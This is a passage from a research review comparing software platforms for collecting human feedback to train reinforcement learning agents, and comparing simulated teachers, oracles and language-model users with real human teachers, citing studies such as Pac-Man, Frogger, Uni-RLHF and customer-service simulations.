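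Research software often loses its support when a project ends. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports that this happened in 2025 to CrowdPlay, a 2021 platform for collecting demonstrations. HIPPO Gym's code is open, so a laboratory could host the web page itself if the Alberta version disappeared, but it would then have to do some of the work the platform was meant to save.

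### Sending the answer before the key press

On a platform like HIPPO Gym, the server sends every picture to the participant, and the participant's computer sends every key press back. If the server waits for a reply before each step, a round trip of 100 milliseconds limits the game to ten steps a second. If it doesn't wait, the participant is always reacting to an old picture.

This delay can also distort the data. Suppose teachers press a key between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after they see a move, as TAMER's simplest rule assumes. On a slow connection with a round trip of 0.4 seconds, the presses reach the server between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds after it made the move. The rule looks back only 0.8 seconds, so it would miss the right move for two-thirds of the presses. Reaction times measured from the server's records would also average 0.9 seconds instead of the true 0.5.

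NiceWebRL hides the delay by computing every possible next state in advance. Suppose a participant has steered the dot to a junction in the maze. Before the participant presses a key, the server computes what would happen if the dot went up, down, left or right, and sends all four pictures to the browser. When the participant presses "left", the browser immediately shows the matching picture and sends the keypress to the server. The server then looks up the matching state, computes the results of the four possible next moves, and sends four more pictures.

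The messages take just as long to travel, but they travel while the participant is deciding what to do. With a 150-millisecond round trip, someone who presses a key every half second would notice no delay, but someone who presses two keys within 50 milliseconds would still wait for the second picture.

The browser also records when each picture appeared and when the participant pressed a key, so network delay doesn't affect the measured response time. Carvalho and colleagues describe a study that depended on these measurements. Participants practised routes through a maze and then had to reach an object they had previously only passed near. When they reused a practised route, their response times suggested they were recalling a stored solution rather than planning a new one. Network delays that varied between participants could easily have hidden this.

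The server needs a picture for each possible action, so the number of pictures grows with the number of actions. In the maze, it sends four pictures for every one the participant sees. An Atari joystick with a button has 18 combinations and would need 18 pictures. Two controls with ten positions each would need 100, and a steering wheel that can stop at any angle would need infinitely many. Carvalho and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which actions people are likely to take, then preparing pictures only for those. They had not built this when they wrote the paper.

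The environment must also be written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, which rules out many existing games. JAX does have a growing collection of games, including Craftax, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The software also supports at most two agents, including the one the participant controls.

JAX also makes it easier to serve many people at once. Its functions don't store state, so the server passes in each participant's current state and gets back the new one. This lets one copy of the maze serve everyone, whereas HIPPO Gym starts a new server for each person. NiceWebRL saves the state after every move, so a participant whose connection drops can resume from the same square.

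The technique is less useful when a participant teaches by praising or scolding the agent than when they give a demonstration. A participant giving a demonstration chooses each move, so it helps to have the results ready. With praise or scolding, the agent chooses the moves, so the browser can't show the next picture until the agent has chosen. Timing the key press in the browser would still help. None of the paper's three case studies involves a person teaching.

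### The partner people preferred

The second case study involves Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. Kunal Jha and colleagues, including Carvalho, used NiceWebRL to pair people with agents trained in different ways. One method, E3T, trains an agent alongside a noisy copy of itself and has it predict what its partner will do. Their own method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent with an exact copy of itself in millions of different computer-generated kitchens.

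People succeeded in more episodes when paired with an E3T agent, but they rated the CEC agent higher and found it more adaptive and human-like. When the researchers reviewed the recorded games, they found that the CEC agent bumped into its human partners less often.

An experimenter who used a simulated partner and counted successful episodes would have chosen E3T. A program can count collisions too, but without the ratings there would have been little reason to think they mattered so much. Fewer collisions may plausibly explain the higher ratings, but the two agents probably differed in other ways that people noticed. The result shows that a score can be a poor guide to what people think of an agent. It doesn't show that teachers prefer the student that scores lower, because the participants were partners rather than teachers.

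The platform helped modestly by showing the questions on screen after each round, while people still remembered the game, and by keeping a complete record of their moves.

McDonald and Gonzalez ran their own version of Overcooked and found another change that wasn't visible in the score. They paired people with a trained agent for 20 episodes and analysed the results of 23 participants. The number of dishes per episode did not change significantly, but people gradually delivered a larger share of them. In a separate group of 18 human pairs, the number of dishes rose steadily. The researchers suggest that the people paired with the agent were probably learning too, but that their improvement didn't show in the number of dishes because the agent could do most of the work alone.

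### Live teaching with CREW

Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) built CREW, a platform for people to guide agents as the agents learn. They complain that most studies of humans working with AI had tested fewer than ten people, often fewer than five, and that some of these people were the researchers. CREW runs on Unity, a system for making commercial video games. Participants use a program on Windows, Mac or Linux instead of a web page. A powerful central computer runs the game and trains the agent, while the participants' computers display the game and collect their responses.

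Each person or program has a role. A *player* controls a character, a *viewer* watches an agent and gives it feedback, and a *server* hosts the session. Several people and several agents can take part at once. In the version of hide-and-seek for larger groups, people and agents can be on either side.

A viewer can press buttons for good and bad, or take over the controls. The viewer can also give feedback by moving the mouse over a window, where its position gives the agent a value at every step. This continuous feedback removes much of the uncertainty about what silence means. But it may be misleading when a viewer stops paying attention, because a mouse left in place keeps giving the same value.

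CREW can also record eye movements, pupil size, brain activity, heartbeat and sound, and match them in time with events in the game. In principle, this could show whether a teacher was looking at the agent when it made a mistake, which would help distinguish teachers who are silent because they approve from those who are distracted. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 participants in a week and report results from feedback and cognitive tests, but none from these recordings. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) describes another system that synchronises bodily signals with play, again for people playing the game themselves.

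Zhang and colleagues ran sessions in parallel, which let them study 50 participants in a week. They call it the largest study so far of people training AI in real time. They seem to overlook a study by Loftin and colleagues nine years earlier, which had 126 volunteers but a much simpler task. The CREW sessions ran on desktop computers with powerful graphics cards, so they don't show how well the platform would work for people at home.

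CREW also includes programmed teachers. Zhang and colleagues recommend them only for finding bugs, because they rely on knowledge of the task that wouldn't be available for a new real-world problem.

### Judging recordings

In many studies the teacher doesn't need to be present while the agent acts. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a web page where people judge recorded episodes. A participant can rate an episode with a slider, drag several episodes into order of quality, or stop at a bad move and enter a better one. They can also demonstrate the task, or mark the important part of the picture with a brush. The software converts all this feedback into one format and uses it to train a reward model.

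Recordings give the researcher more control, because every participant can see the same clips and the researcher can choose their order. RLHF-Blender can show clips at random, pick those that are hardest for the reward model, or start with poor play and move on to better play, as if the agent were learning. The last option would suit a larger version of the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which people judged the same step differently depending on what they had seen the dog do before.

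The drawback of recordings is that the agent doesn't respond to the teacher. If a teacher's praise would have taught the agent to go in circles, the teacher never sees this happen, so the researcher can't find out whether the teacher would start to punish it. RLHF-Blender can also train an agent during the session, but its developers warn that this takes careful synchronisation and prefer the recorded mode.

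Metz and colleagues propose using the platform to measure how reliable people's judgements are. They start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the rewards by a number, β. The higher β is, the more closely people's choices follow the rewards. People choose at random when β = 0, and β = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Researchers who simulate teachers usually just assume a value. Metz and colleagues suggest estimating it from several influences:

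β = α₁β(type of feedback) + α₂β(task) + α₃β(stage of training) + …

The weights α could all be equal, which makes β a simple average. If the estimates were 3 for comparisons, 1 for a difficult task and 2 for a late stage of training, β would be 2. People would then have an 88% chance of picking a clip that is better by 1, compared with 73% in the ordinary model.

Adding up the influences is a strong simplification. A difficult task may ruin people's demonstrations but hardly affect their comparisons, and a single number for the task can't represent both effects. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that measuring every influence separately is generally not feasible. They also say they had not yet fully evaluated the system, for instance in a large user study.

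*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) did collect human judgements on a large scale. Its platform is a website where many annotators can work at the same time, each on their own clips. About 100 paid workers, none with research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, labelled data for 30 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and driving. The data cover more than 15 million steps of behaviour. The team also compared the workers' labels with those generated by a program, and removed unreliable labels from the workers' data.

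Annotators can give five kinds of feedback. They can choose the better of two clips, compare the clips on several qualities separately, or rate one clip as good, average or bad. They can also mark the important objects in a picture, or the decisive moments in a clip. For Atari games, the software can first draw a box around every object, so the annotator only has to remove the irrelevant boxes.

Only the plain comparisons had a large-scale test. In a smaller test, annotators compared clips of a simulated walking robot on speed, stride, choice of leg, torso height and how human it looked. Yuan and colleagues trained a policy that takes target values for these qualities, then changed the targets every 200 steps, and the robot's speed and height changed accordingly. A single overall preference could not have allowed this control, because it doesn't show whether the annotator liked the speed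 or the posture.

Uni-RLHF can also draw clips from an agent that is still learning, but the annotator still judges stored behaviour while training runs separately. This is enough to study whether people choose clips by their total reward or by how they end, but researchers need a live agent to study how teachers adapt to a student.

### More roles, and the releases of 2026

*SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) is a Python framework designed to support many human roles, whereas the platforms described so far mostly assume that the researcher knows what the person's job is. It wraps around existing environments and learning algorithms and gives each participant a role and a communication channel. In one of its eight examples, a person and an agent hand control of a car back and forth. In another, several people teach several agents by demonstration. In a third, an agent controls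 a dam while upstream residents, downstream residents and operators try to agree on how much water it should release.

The usual picture of one teacher and one student is too narrow for these examples. The villagers and the operators want different things, so there is no single correct policy for a programmed teacher to know. But Aydın and colleagues present the examples as illustrations and report no study with participants. They planned to build only some of the examples at first, and had not yet added audio and video.

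Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG), which McDonald and Gonzalez released in 2026, handles network delay differently. It can use a tool called Pyodide to run the Python environment inside the participant's browser. If the whole maze is on the participant's computer, a key press doesn't have to travel over the network, and the number of possible actions no longer matters.

This gets harder with two human players, because each browser has its own copy of the game and the copies have to match. MUG borrows a solution from online fighting games. Suppose the other cook has been walking left. The browser keeps them walking left until the next message arrives. If the message shows that they stopped three frames ago, the browser goes back to that point, replays the three frames with the cook standing still, and updates the display. The environment therefore has to give exactly the same result each time it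 replays the same moves.

Players can barely see such corrections, but they could mislead researchers studying teaching. Someone who pressed "bad" during those three frames might have been judging a step that never happened, so the record would have to include both what was on the screen and what actually happened.

McDonald and Gonzalez also released CoGrid, a library for building small grid worlds. The same environment can train agents at up to 5.6 million steps a second on a graphics card, or run at about 450 steps a second in a form that works in a browser, which is more than enough for a person. Their studies show that MUG can recruit people, pair them up and record their games. But all the environments in those studies ran on the server, so the studies didn't test how MUG handles network delay. MUG has no chat yet, and possible extensions include demonstrations and preferences.

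Experiments in which people talk to language models have spread faster. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, 2025) reports that 88 experimenters ran studies with 9,195 participants in 12 months on an open-source platform for live group discussions. *Pairit* (2026) describes a similar system for people who work with AI. It comes from the founders of the company that maintains the system, who are now giving outside laboratories early access. Neither platform trains a reinforcement learning agent from a person's feedback, but both suggest that researchers will use shared software when it fits their questions. *Pairit* adds that laboratories using the software still have to arrange ethics review, recruitment and hosting.

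### Which features have people used?

The platforms can do much more than researchers have reported doing with them. Of the papers that introduce the platforms in the table, only those on CREW and Uni-RLHF report studies in which people's feedback trained agents. In the NiceWebRL and MUG studies, participants played alone or with a partner. Most of the findings about teachers in the previous section came from purpose-built experiments, several of which long predate these platforms.

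| Platform | Live or recorded | People per session | Kinds of input | Environments | Recruitment tools | Status: used in a reported study | Status: planned, or built but not used in that study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPPO Gym (2021) | Live | One | Demonstrations, good or bad, clicks, game speed | OpenAI Gym, mainly with few actions | Works with Mechanical Turk | None in its paper; later test release | Rewinding, more games and algorithms |
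| RLHF-Blender (2023) | Mainly recorded | One | Ratings, rankings, corrections, demonstrations, marked regions | Various, including small grid worlds | None described | None | Large user study |
| CREW (2024) | Live | Several | Good or bad, mouse position, taking control | Unity games | None described | 50 people trained agents | Bodily signals (built); robotics tasks (planned) |
| Uni-RLHF (2024) | Mainly recorded | Many, working separately | Comparisons, separate qualities, ratings, marked objects, key moments | Simulated robots, Atari, driving, grid worlds | None described; paid team | About 100 annotators, mainly making comparisons | Large-scale tests of the other inputs |
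| NiceWebRL (2025) | Live | One, with or without an agent as partner | Key presses, clicks, questionnaires | JAX environments | None described; one study used CloudResearch | Playing alone, with a trained partner or with a chatbot's advice | More than two agents, large sets of actions |
| SHARPIE (2025) | Both | Several | Feedback, demonstrations, text, choice of policy | Gymnasium and similar | Links to recruitment services | None | Several of its eight examples; audio and video |
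| MUG (2026) | Live | Several | Game controls, questionnaires | Gymnasium and PettingZoo, its equivalent for several agents | Completion codes for Prolific and Mechanical Turk | Playing with an agent or another person | Running in the browser (built); chat, demonstrations, preferences (planned) |

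## When can a program stand in for a human teacher?

A *simulated teacher* is a program that takes a human teacher's place, such as one that knows the shortest route through the maze. Researchers usually call it an *oracle* if it answers from a known reward function or a known good policy, although an oracle can still give bad advice. The way a simulated teacher works partly determines how much researchers can learn about human teaching from experiments with it.

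### How to build a teacher

The simplest simulated teacher, or oracle, reads the environment reward. To compare two clips, it picks the one with the larger total reward. The 2017 experiment with clips of Atari games used this kind of oracle as well as human judges. According to Metz, Geiszl and colleagues in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), that oracle gave the wrong answer 10% of the time to imitate human error. Metz and colleagues built oracles for six kinds of feedback. To rate a clip from 1 to 10, their program divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and finds the band the clip falls in. To correct a clip, it goes back to the state where the clip began, lets an expert agent play from there, and keeps the new clip if it earns more reward than the original.

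Another design uses an agent that has already learned the task. It can advise a student by suggesting the move it would make, or grade the student's moves by comparing them with its own. This is useful for research but rarely outside it, because someone has to solve the task before the teacher exists. Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) remark in a footnote to *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* that training a new agent from scratch is arguably unnecessary once a trained one exists.

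Real teachers make mistakes, so some researchers add errors to their oracles. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, around this idea. They consider human input too slow for quick evaluation and perfect preferences unrealistic, so they simulate teachers with "a wide array of irrationalities". They measure how well algorithms perform and how well they handle these irrationalities.

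The type of error matters as much as how often it occurs. A program that reverses 10% of its answers is equally likely to err whether one clip is far better than the other or barely better. A program that follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the wrong clip only 0.7% of the time when the difference in reward is 5, but 48% of the time when it is 0.1. Both programs make random errors, which tend to cancel out over many judgements. An algorithm that learns well despite random errors may still fail with a person who keeps repeating the same mistake.

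A program can also copy a particular teacher. Knox and Stone used this approach with the 19 people who had taught their simulated car. *CueLearner* describes a network trained on labels such as "further left" to predict how the teacher would change any action. The program can then adjust each proposed action without the teacher present, repeating until the network predicts almost no further change. With steps of 5 degrees, a billiards shot aimed 20 degrees too far to the right would need about four adjustments. GUIDE, a 2024 system in which people rate an agent continuously, also trains a copy of its teacher to take over.

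Copies like this can be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In one *CueLearner* test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a building quite different from its training environments. A route planner that could change the robot's direction by up to 180 degrees raised its success rate from 68% to 93%, but the trained network, given the same freedom, lowered it to 61%. A copy also keeps whatever standards the teacher had while labelling, so it can't show whether the teacher would have become stricter as the agent improved.

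The newest simulated teachers are models trained on large collections of text and images. A vision-language embedding model converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the picture matches the sentence. Given the sentence "open the door", the model can score every frame of two clips and choose the clip with the higher total. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such models couldn't teach a simulated robot arm by themselves because their scores were too noisy. The paper describes a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as accurate, but that model took about five seconds per answer, compared with less than 0.009 seconds for an embedding model.

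One solution combines two teachers, an embedding model and an oracle. The embedding model labels every pair of clips, and the program compares each label with the predictions of the reward model it is training. It keeps labels that fit the predictions and reverses a label if the reward model gives the labeled choice a probability below one in a thousand. It sends some of the pairs in between to the oracle. This method needed 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers than one that relied on the oracle alone, and performed at least as well.

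Ghosh and colleagues note that the oracle could be a person, but they report no test with people. The saving may be smaller with human teachers, because the program queries the oracle about cases that are hard for its own models, and many of those may be hard for people too. An oracle that reads the true reward is equally reliable on hard and easy cases.

### What simulation makes possible

*CueLearner* tests whether labels like "further left" teach an agent faster than "good" and "bad". It gives a typical reason for using oracles, which is that having people label data for every experiment and every random repeat would be impractical. A trained agent supplied the labels for billiards, and a route planner supplied them for the robot.

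Their figures support this. They later gave the robot 500 labels themselves, which took just under 40 minutes. In simulation, the robot needed at least 350 labels of the "further left" kind and about ten times as many good-or-bad labels. At the same pace, 3,500 good-or-bad labels would take more than four and a half hours. The study averaged each result over five runs, so labelling for a single condition would take about 23 hours.

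Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments and generated five sets of 10,000 examples for each combination, or three million examples in total. At five seconds each, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to produce them, which is about two years of full-time work.

Simulated teachers are also easier to control. An experimenter can give two algorithms the same teacher, whereas a person who has taught one agent brings that experience to the next. The experimenter can double the teacher's error rate without changing anything else, which is impossible with people.

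However, the *CueLearner* comparison depends on an oracle that always gives the correct direction for adjusting the action. When giving good-or-bad labels, the oracle approved any billiards shot within 5 degrees of the correct one and any robot movement within 20 degrees, because these limits gave the best results. Human teachers would have their own idea of what was close enough, and would often misjudge the angle. The experiment shows that directions are more informative than good-or-bad labels when both are correct, but it can't show which kind people give more accurately or find easier to give.

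The only human labels came from the authors, who chose between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". The resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. This confirms that people can give such labels, but the authors had designed the method and were unlikely to find it confusing.

### Twenty-six people and an oracle

Cederborg and colleagues tested whether an oracle is a fair substitute for human teachers. They expected people to give useful feedback on Pac-Man, but less useful than an oracle's.

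In their version of the game, Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all. He loses 1 point per step and 500 if the ghost catches him. The researchers recorded themselves playing a series of games, then asked 26 volunteers from their campus to judge Pac-Man's moves by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move to give them time. All the volunteers had first played the game for five minutes and practised on another recording.

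The oracle judged the same moves. To build it, the researchers used Q-learning to find a policy that always won. The oracle marked a move as good if this policy would have made it and as bad otherwise, but gave no feedback on moves that hadn't come up during the Q-learning run.

Each teacher's judgements then guided new agents, which played 1,000 games each. These agents used Q-learning combined with policy shaping, which turns good and bad marks into a probability that a move is right. Every agent eventually learned to play well, so the researchers compared average scores over all 1,000 games. A higher average means the agent learned faster.

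| Teacher | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle raised the average by 18 points on each board, while the volunteers raised it by 36 on one and 59 on the other, two to three times as much. But the 780 human-taught agents learned from only 26 people, so we can infer little from the paper's narrow margins of error about how other people would do.

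The oracle did worse because its feedback allowed for only one way to win. The researchers examined its judgements and found that it had punished moves that led to victory by a different route. Its feedback was sound when only one move would escape the ghost, but elsewhere it often marked good moves as bad, whereas people recognised that several moves could be good.

Such mistakes do more harm than steering the agent towards another winning route would. Suppose Pac-Man is at a crossing with four possible moves, and the recording shows a good one. If the agent has no other information and assumes that teachers are right 70% of the time, a "good" from a person raises its chance of making that move from 25% to 32%. A "bad" from the oracle lowers it to 17% and makes the other three moves more likely, including any that lead to the ghost, because the mark doesn't indicate which move the oracle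 would have preferred.

A better program might have matched the volunteers, so the experiment doesn't show that people have an ability programs lack. Q-learning estimates the value of every move, and an oracle could use those estimates to approve any move nearly as good as the best one. The experiment does show that an oracle with a perfect record at the task can be a worse teacher than an ordinary student, and the researchers learned this only because they tested both.

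### What people meant by silence

Volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of moves. To study this, the researchers asked them to judge the same recordings again, mirrored to look new. This time, the researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean he had made no mistake, and the other half that he would take it to mean he could have done better.

When volunteers were told that silence meant "good", they lost most or all of their advantage over the oracle. They were supposed to press the "good" key only when they were sure a move was the best one, so the agent probably received fewer clear signs of approval. Telling volunteers that silence meant "could be better" made little difference. The two groups' second sessions differed only in this instruction, so tiredness or practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The oracle would have given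 the same feedback whatever the instructions.

The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating it as approval helped the agent learn, even when the volunteers had been told that it meant the opposite. The recordings showed games played by the researchers, whose moves were much better than random. When the researchers replaced all the feedback with "good" for every move, the agent did better than when they replaced it with "bad". An agent could therefore benefit from treating silence as approval even if the silence meant nothing, so the result doesn't establish that people naturally stay silent when they approve. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for tests on other tasks.

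### One good policy is enough for advice

Burn and colleagues found a much smaller difference between people and programs. Their task was Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. An agent learning the game moves too fast for a person to advise it in time, so the researchers built an interface that lets the teacher stop the game, rewind up to 50 steps and take over.

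The human teachers were 49 college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Each had ten minutes and could advise the agent on up to 5,000 steps. For comparison, an agent that had already learned Frogger taught new agents in three ways, including advising only in important situations and advising only when the new agent was about to make a mistake in such a situation.

Agents reached an average reward of 26.38 without a teacher, 40.96 with the students' help, and 41.78, 42.46 and 44.80 with the three program teachers. The programs did slightly better, but they had to stay available throughout training, whereas most of the students used up their advice within the first 100 of about 5,000 episodes. The students were also at a disadvantage because the system recorded an instruction to do nothing whenever they hesitated.

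The Frogger programs and the Pac-Man oracle each relied on a single learned policy but used it differently. A teacher who gives advice needs to know only one good move in each situation, because the agent makes that move, while a teacher who judges the agent's own choices has to recognise all the good moves. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, though the games and the learning methods also differed.

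Burn and colleagues also found that a student's immediate success as a teacher was a poor guide to how well the agent played after further practice. They divided the students according to how well their agents played at the end of the lesson. After further practice, agents from the less successful group reached 42.22, compared with 39.27 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the 1,470 agents came from only 49 lessons, so the study needs to be repeated. The researchers suggest that the less successful teachers had encouraged more exploration. A simulation would probably leave out such teachers, because experimenters normally choose their best trained agent as the teacher.

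### Crowd workers and scripted labels

For the Uni-RLHF project, Yuan and colleagues had a team of about 100 paid workers compare clips. They also generated labels with a program that read the environment reward. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each model to train agents on stored data. They then scored the agents by the environment reward, which should have favoured the program because its labels came from the same reward.

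The table shows the results for five Atari games and three driving tasks. The last column shows agents trained directly on the built-in reward.

| Task | Program's labels | Workers' labels | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |
| Driving: cruising | 55% | 62% | 71% |
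| Driving: left turn | 52% | 70% | 53% |
| Driving: another car cuts in | 81% | 80% | 85% |

The workers' labels led to better results on all five games. The differences were clear on Breakout and the left turn, but those on Boxing, Enduro and Pong were too small to mean much with three training runs each.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the program's labels are shortsighted. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and scores only when a brick breaks. If the paddle is moving into position in one clip and the ball is about to fall past it in another, but no brick breaks in either, the program labels the clips as equal. A person sees that the second player is about to lose the ball. TAMER assumes that teachers have this kind of foresight.

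Yuan and colleagues got mixed results on simulated robots, where they tried three learning algorithms, two designs of reward model and three groups of tasks. The program's labels gave the higher average in 11 of these 18 combinations and the workers' labels in seven, so an experimenter who tried only one combination could have reached either conclusion. With one algorithm, the program's labels were slightly ahead in all six combinations. With the other two, the workers' labels were ahead in all six combinations that used the more complex reward model, but in only one of the six that used the simpler one.

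These results also depended on careful preparation. The workers received five examples explained by experts, and the team discarded labels from workers who did badly on test questions. On the left-turn task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98%. The study therefore compares a program with instructed and filtered workers. This is fair for a company that plans to manage its workers the same way, but it provides little evidence about what untrained people would do. Yuan and colleagues list the lack of a deep analysis of human irrationality as a limitation.

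### Which feedback works best?

In experiments with their six oracles, Metz and colleagues found that other forms of feedback often taught a reward as well as comparisons of clips did, or better. They used these results to question the common view that comparisons work best. Descriptions, in which the teacher scores a type of situation and action instead of a particular clip, generally gave the best results. They were also less affected by added errors than ratings or comparisons were.

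The program's results are a risky basis for deciding that experimenters should ask people for descriptions. The program sorted recorded moments into as many as 10,000 groups of similar situations and actions, and gave each group its average reward. For a walking robot, a group might consist of certain joint angles and motor forces. People would struggle to recognise such a group, let alone score it, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this feedback would be difficult.

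The ranking also depends on how many errors the teacher makes with each kind of feedback. Metz and colleagues used the same simple pattern of random errors for every kind, at comparable levels. If people are much more accurate at comparing clips than at rating them, as many researchers believe, the ranking with human teachers could be quite different. They call for human-subject studies to find realistic error rates.

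Some of their findings don't depend on these guesses. In one environment, agents learned to walk almost as well as the expert from a reward model that had little in common with the true reward, so a reward model doesn't have to resemble the true reward to be useful. The researchers needed an environment whose true reward they knew to find this out, and human teachers would have added nothing.

### Language models that play the user

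Unlike an oracle, a language model can write as if it were asking a question, ignoring advice or losing patience, and researchers now use such models to play the people that AI assistants are supposed to help. Developers use these simulated users to test and sometimes train assistants, though they don't teach an agent the way the Pac-Man volunteers did. In 2026, three studies compared simulated users with people.

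In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated kitchens, apartments and phone settings in which a model plays a user doing a task while an assistant watches and advises. Instructions set the simulated user's skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. The program also has the user make mistakes at set points, such as skipping a step in a recipe.

In the kitchen, 45 people each worked with three assistants and ranked them. Zheng and colleagues had also used language models to score the assistants. These scores agreed with people's rankings in 78.5% of paired comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to detect large differences between assistants, but the scores contradicted people's rankings in about one comparison in five.

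The researchers also compared the simulated users' behaviour with that of the participants, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.98 for how requests for guidance varied with tolerance for interruptions, and 0.88 for how disagreement varied with trust. It was only 0.05 for how often users spoke. The simulated users talked far more than people did, possibly because the program repeatedly prompted the model to choose whether to speak. The match was 0 for how the habit of doing several things at once varied with speed, since fast and slow participants hardly differed in that habit.

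The choice of model to simulate the user also mattered, and it made a much bigger difference than training the assistant did. Before extra training, a small assistant succeeded in 33.3% of kitchen tasks when Gemini 3.7 Flash simulated the user, and in 64.4% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Training the assistant with simulated users raised these figures to 42.2% and 67.8%.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared simulated customers with real people. In it, 451 people contacted an automated customer-service agent about 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The study's similarity index averages six scores, including how politely customers write, how much information they give at once, how they react to errors and how they rate the service.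 Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, while the best model scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the relevant details at the start, rarely showed frustration and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated it too generously. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general-purpose models.

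The human participants were also playing a part, because they followed written descriptions of customers. Someone whose own flight had just been cancelled might be less patient. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger than the study suggests. But developers have since released much stronger models, such as GPT-5.1, than those in the main comparison, and some may be better at playing customers.

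*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied the retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors can cancel out, so a simulation might give the right average and still be wrong about both kinds of task. The simulated customers were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on them would know least about how well the agent served these groups.

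### Cheap preferences for language models

Developers of language models have gone furthest in replacing human teachers. Instead of paying people to compare answers for training a reward model, they can use another language model. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI preference costs less than a cent.

Some early studies found that AI preferences could replace human ones completely, especially when the studies tested only ordinary chat. Later work on a wider range of tasks favours having people label the difficult cases and a model label the rest. Ghosh and colleagues divide the work similarly for robots. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback, but expects large projects to add human data eventually. Companies still treat their human data as a major advantage, but Lambert notes that nobody has properly studied why,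 or whether human data gives finer control over a finished product.

His rule of thumb is that human preferences have high noise and low bias, while AI preferences have low noise and high bias. Suppose 55% of users prefer the shorter of two styles of answer, but a model biased toward long answers chooses the shorter style only 45% of the time. A thousand human labels, at a dollar each, would estimate the users' preference to within about 3 points. The same money would buy 100,000 AI labels, which would estimate the model's rate to within 0.3 points but still be wrong about the users. More AI labels would shrink the margin of error without correcting the bias.

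Lambert cites research showing that language models rate their own answers higher than those of other models. This bias can be hard to notice because a model's labels are consistent with one another. A developer who uses a model as the only judge may train a new model to write like the judge, and the judge will keep giving it higher scores as the resemblance grows.

### A rule for choosing

Simulations are the right tool for many questions about algorithms. They can show whether the code works, whether an algorithm settles on the right policy given a certain pattern of feedback, and which of two algorithms needs fewer labels from the same teacher. They can also show how quickly learning gets worse as a particular kind of error becomes more common. Using people would make these experiments slower and their results harder to interpret.

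A simulation can at best give a range for how well an algorithm will work with people. An experimenter can test error rates from 0 to 40%, and a later study can find out where people fall in that range. In the dog-training studies by Loftin and colleagues, for example, 3.4% to 8.5% of people's feedback was wrong. But the range is useful only if people's errors resemble the simulated ones. A supposedly perfect teacher also may not mark the upper end of the range. The Pac-Man oracle seemed to mark it, but 26 volunteers did better. An oracle that approved every winning move would have given a more credible limit.

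A simulation can't answer other questions because the experimenter has to build the answers into the program. These include whether people can tell which way to adjust a robot's movement, what they mean by silence, how instructions change their feedback, and whether they lose interest after half an hour. An experimenter can program a simulated teacher to be silent 30% of the time, but finding out that 30% was realistic required observing people, as in the Pac-Man study.

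Language models complicate this rule, because nobody decides in advance exactly how often a simulated user will complain or ask for help. The simulated users' behaviour can surprise the experimenter and reveal problems worth investigating. But it can't serve as evidence about people until someone has compared the specific behaviour in question with what people do. In the simulated kitchen, the simulated users closely matched people in when they asked for guidance, but they talked far too much.

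## How do people use reward and punishment when they teach?

In the mid-2000s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab built Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which the player trains a simulated cook to bake a cake. Most earlier systems that let people control an agent's reward had treated a person's signal like any other reward from the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal doubted that people would use the signal this way, so they recorded how 18 participants used it.

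### Praise for an empty bowl

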